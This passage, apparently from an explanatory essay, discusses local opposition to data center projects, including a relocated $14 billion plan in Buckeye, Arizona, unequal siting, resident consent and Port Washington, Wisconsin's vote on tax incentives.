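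Opposition can also move a project to a nearby site instead of stopping it. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents objected to its height and noise. Three months later it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so the $14 billion stayed in its total of blocked investment. The move satisfied people near the original site but did little for anyone worried about electricity use or AI itself.

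Relocating data center projects can be unfair as well as ineffective. Mahoney reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and towns whose residents have lawyers and free time are better able to block them. This is a reason to prefer statewide rules on cost, noise and water to separate disputes in each town.

The opponents' best reply is that residents have not consented. Residents live with the noise and may pay for the power lines, while most of the profit goes elsewhere, and in places like Festus they were not told whose building it was. This reply is weaker where an elected council approved the project after open hearings, since that is how towns agree to most things. Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a 1.3-gigawatt data center for Oracle and OpenAI is under construction, has tried a compromise. Its residents voted two to one that the city must ask them before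 it grants tax incentives to large projects, and business groups have challenged the rule in court.
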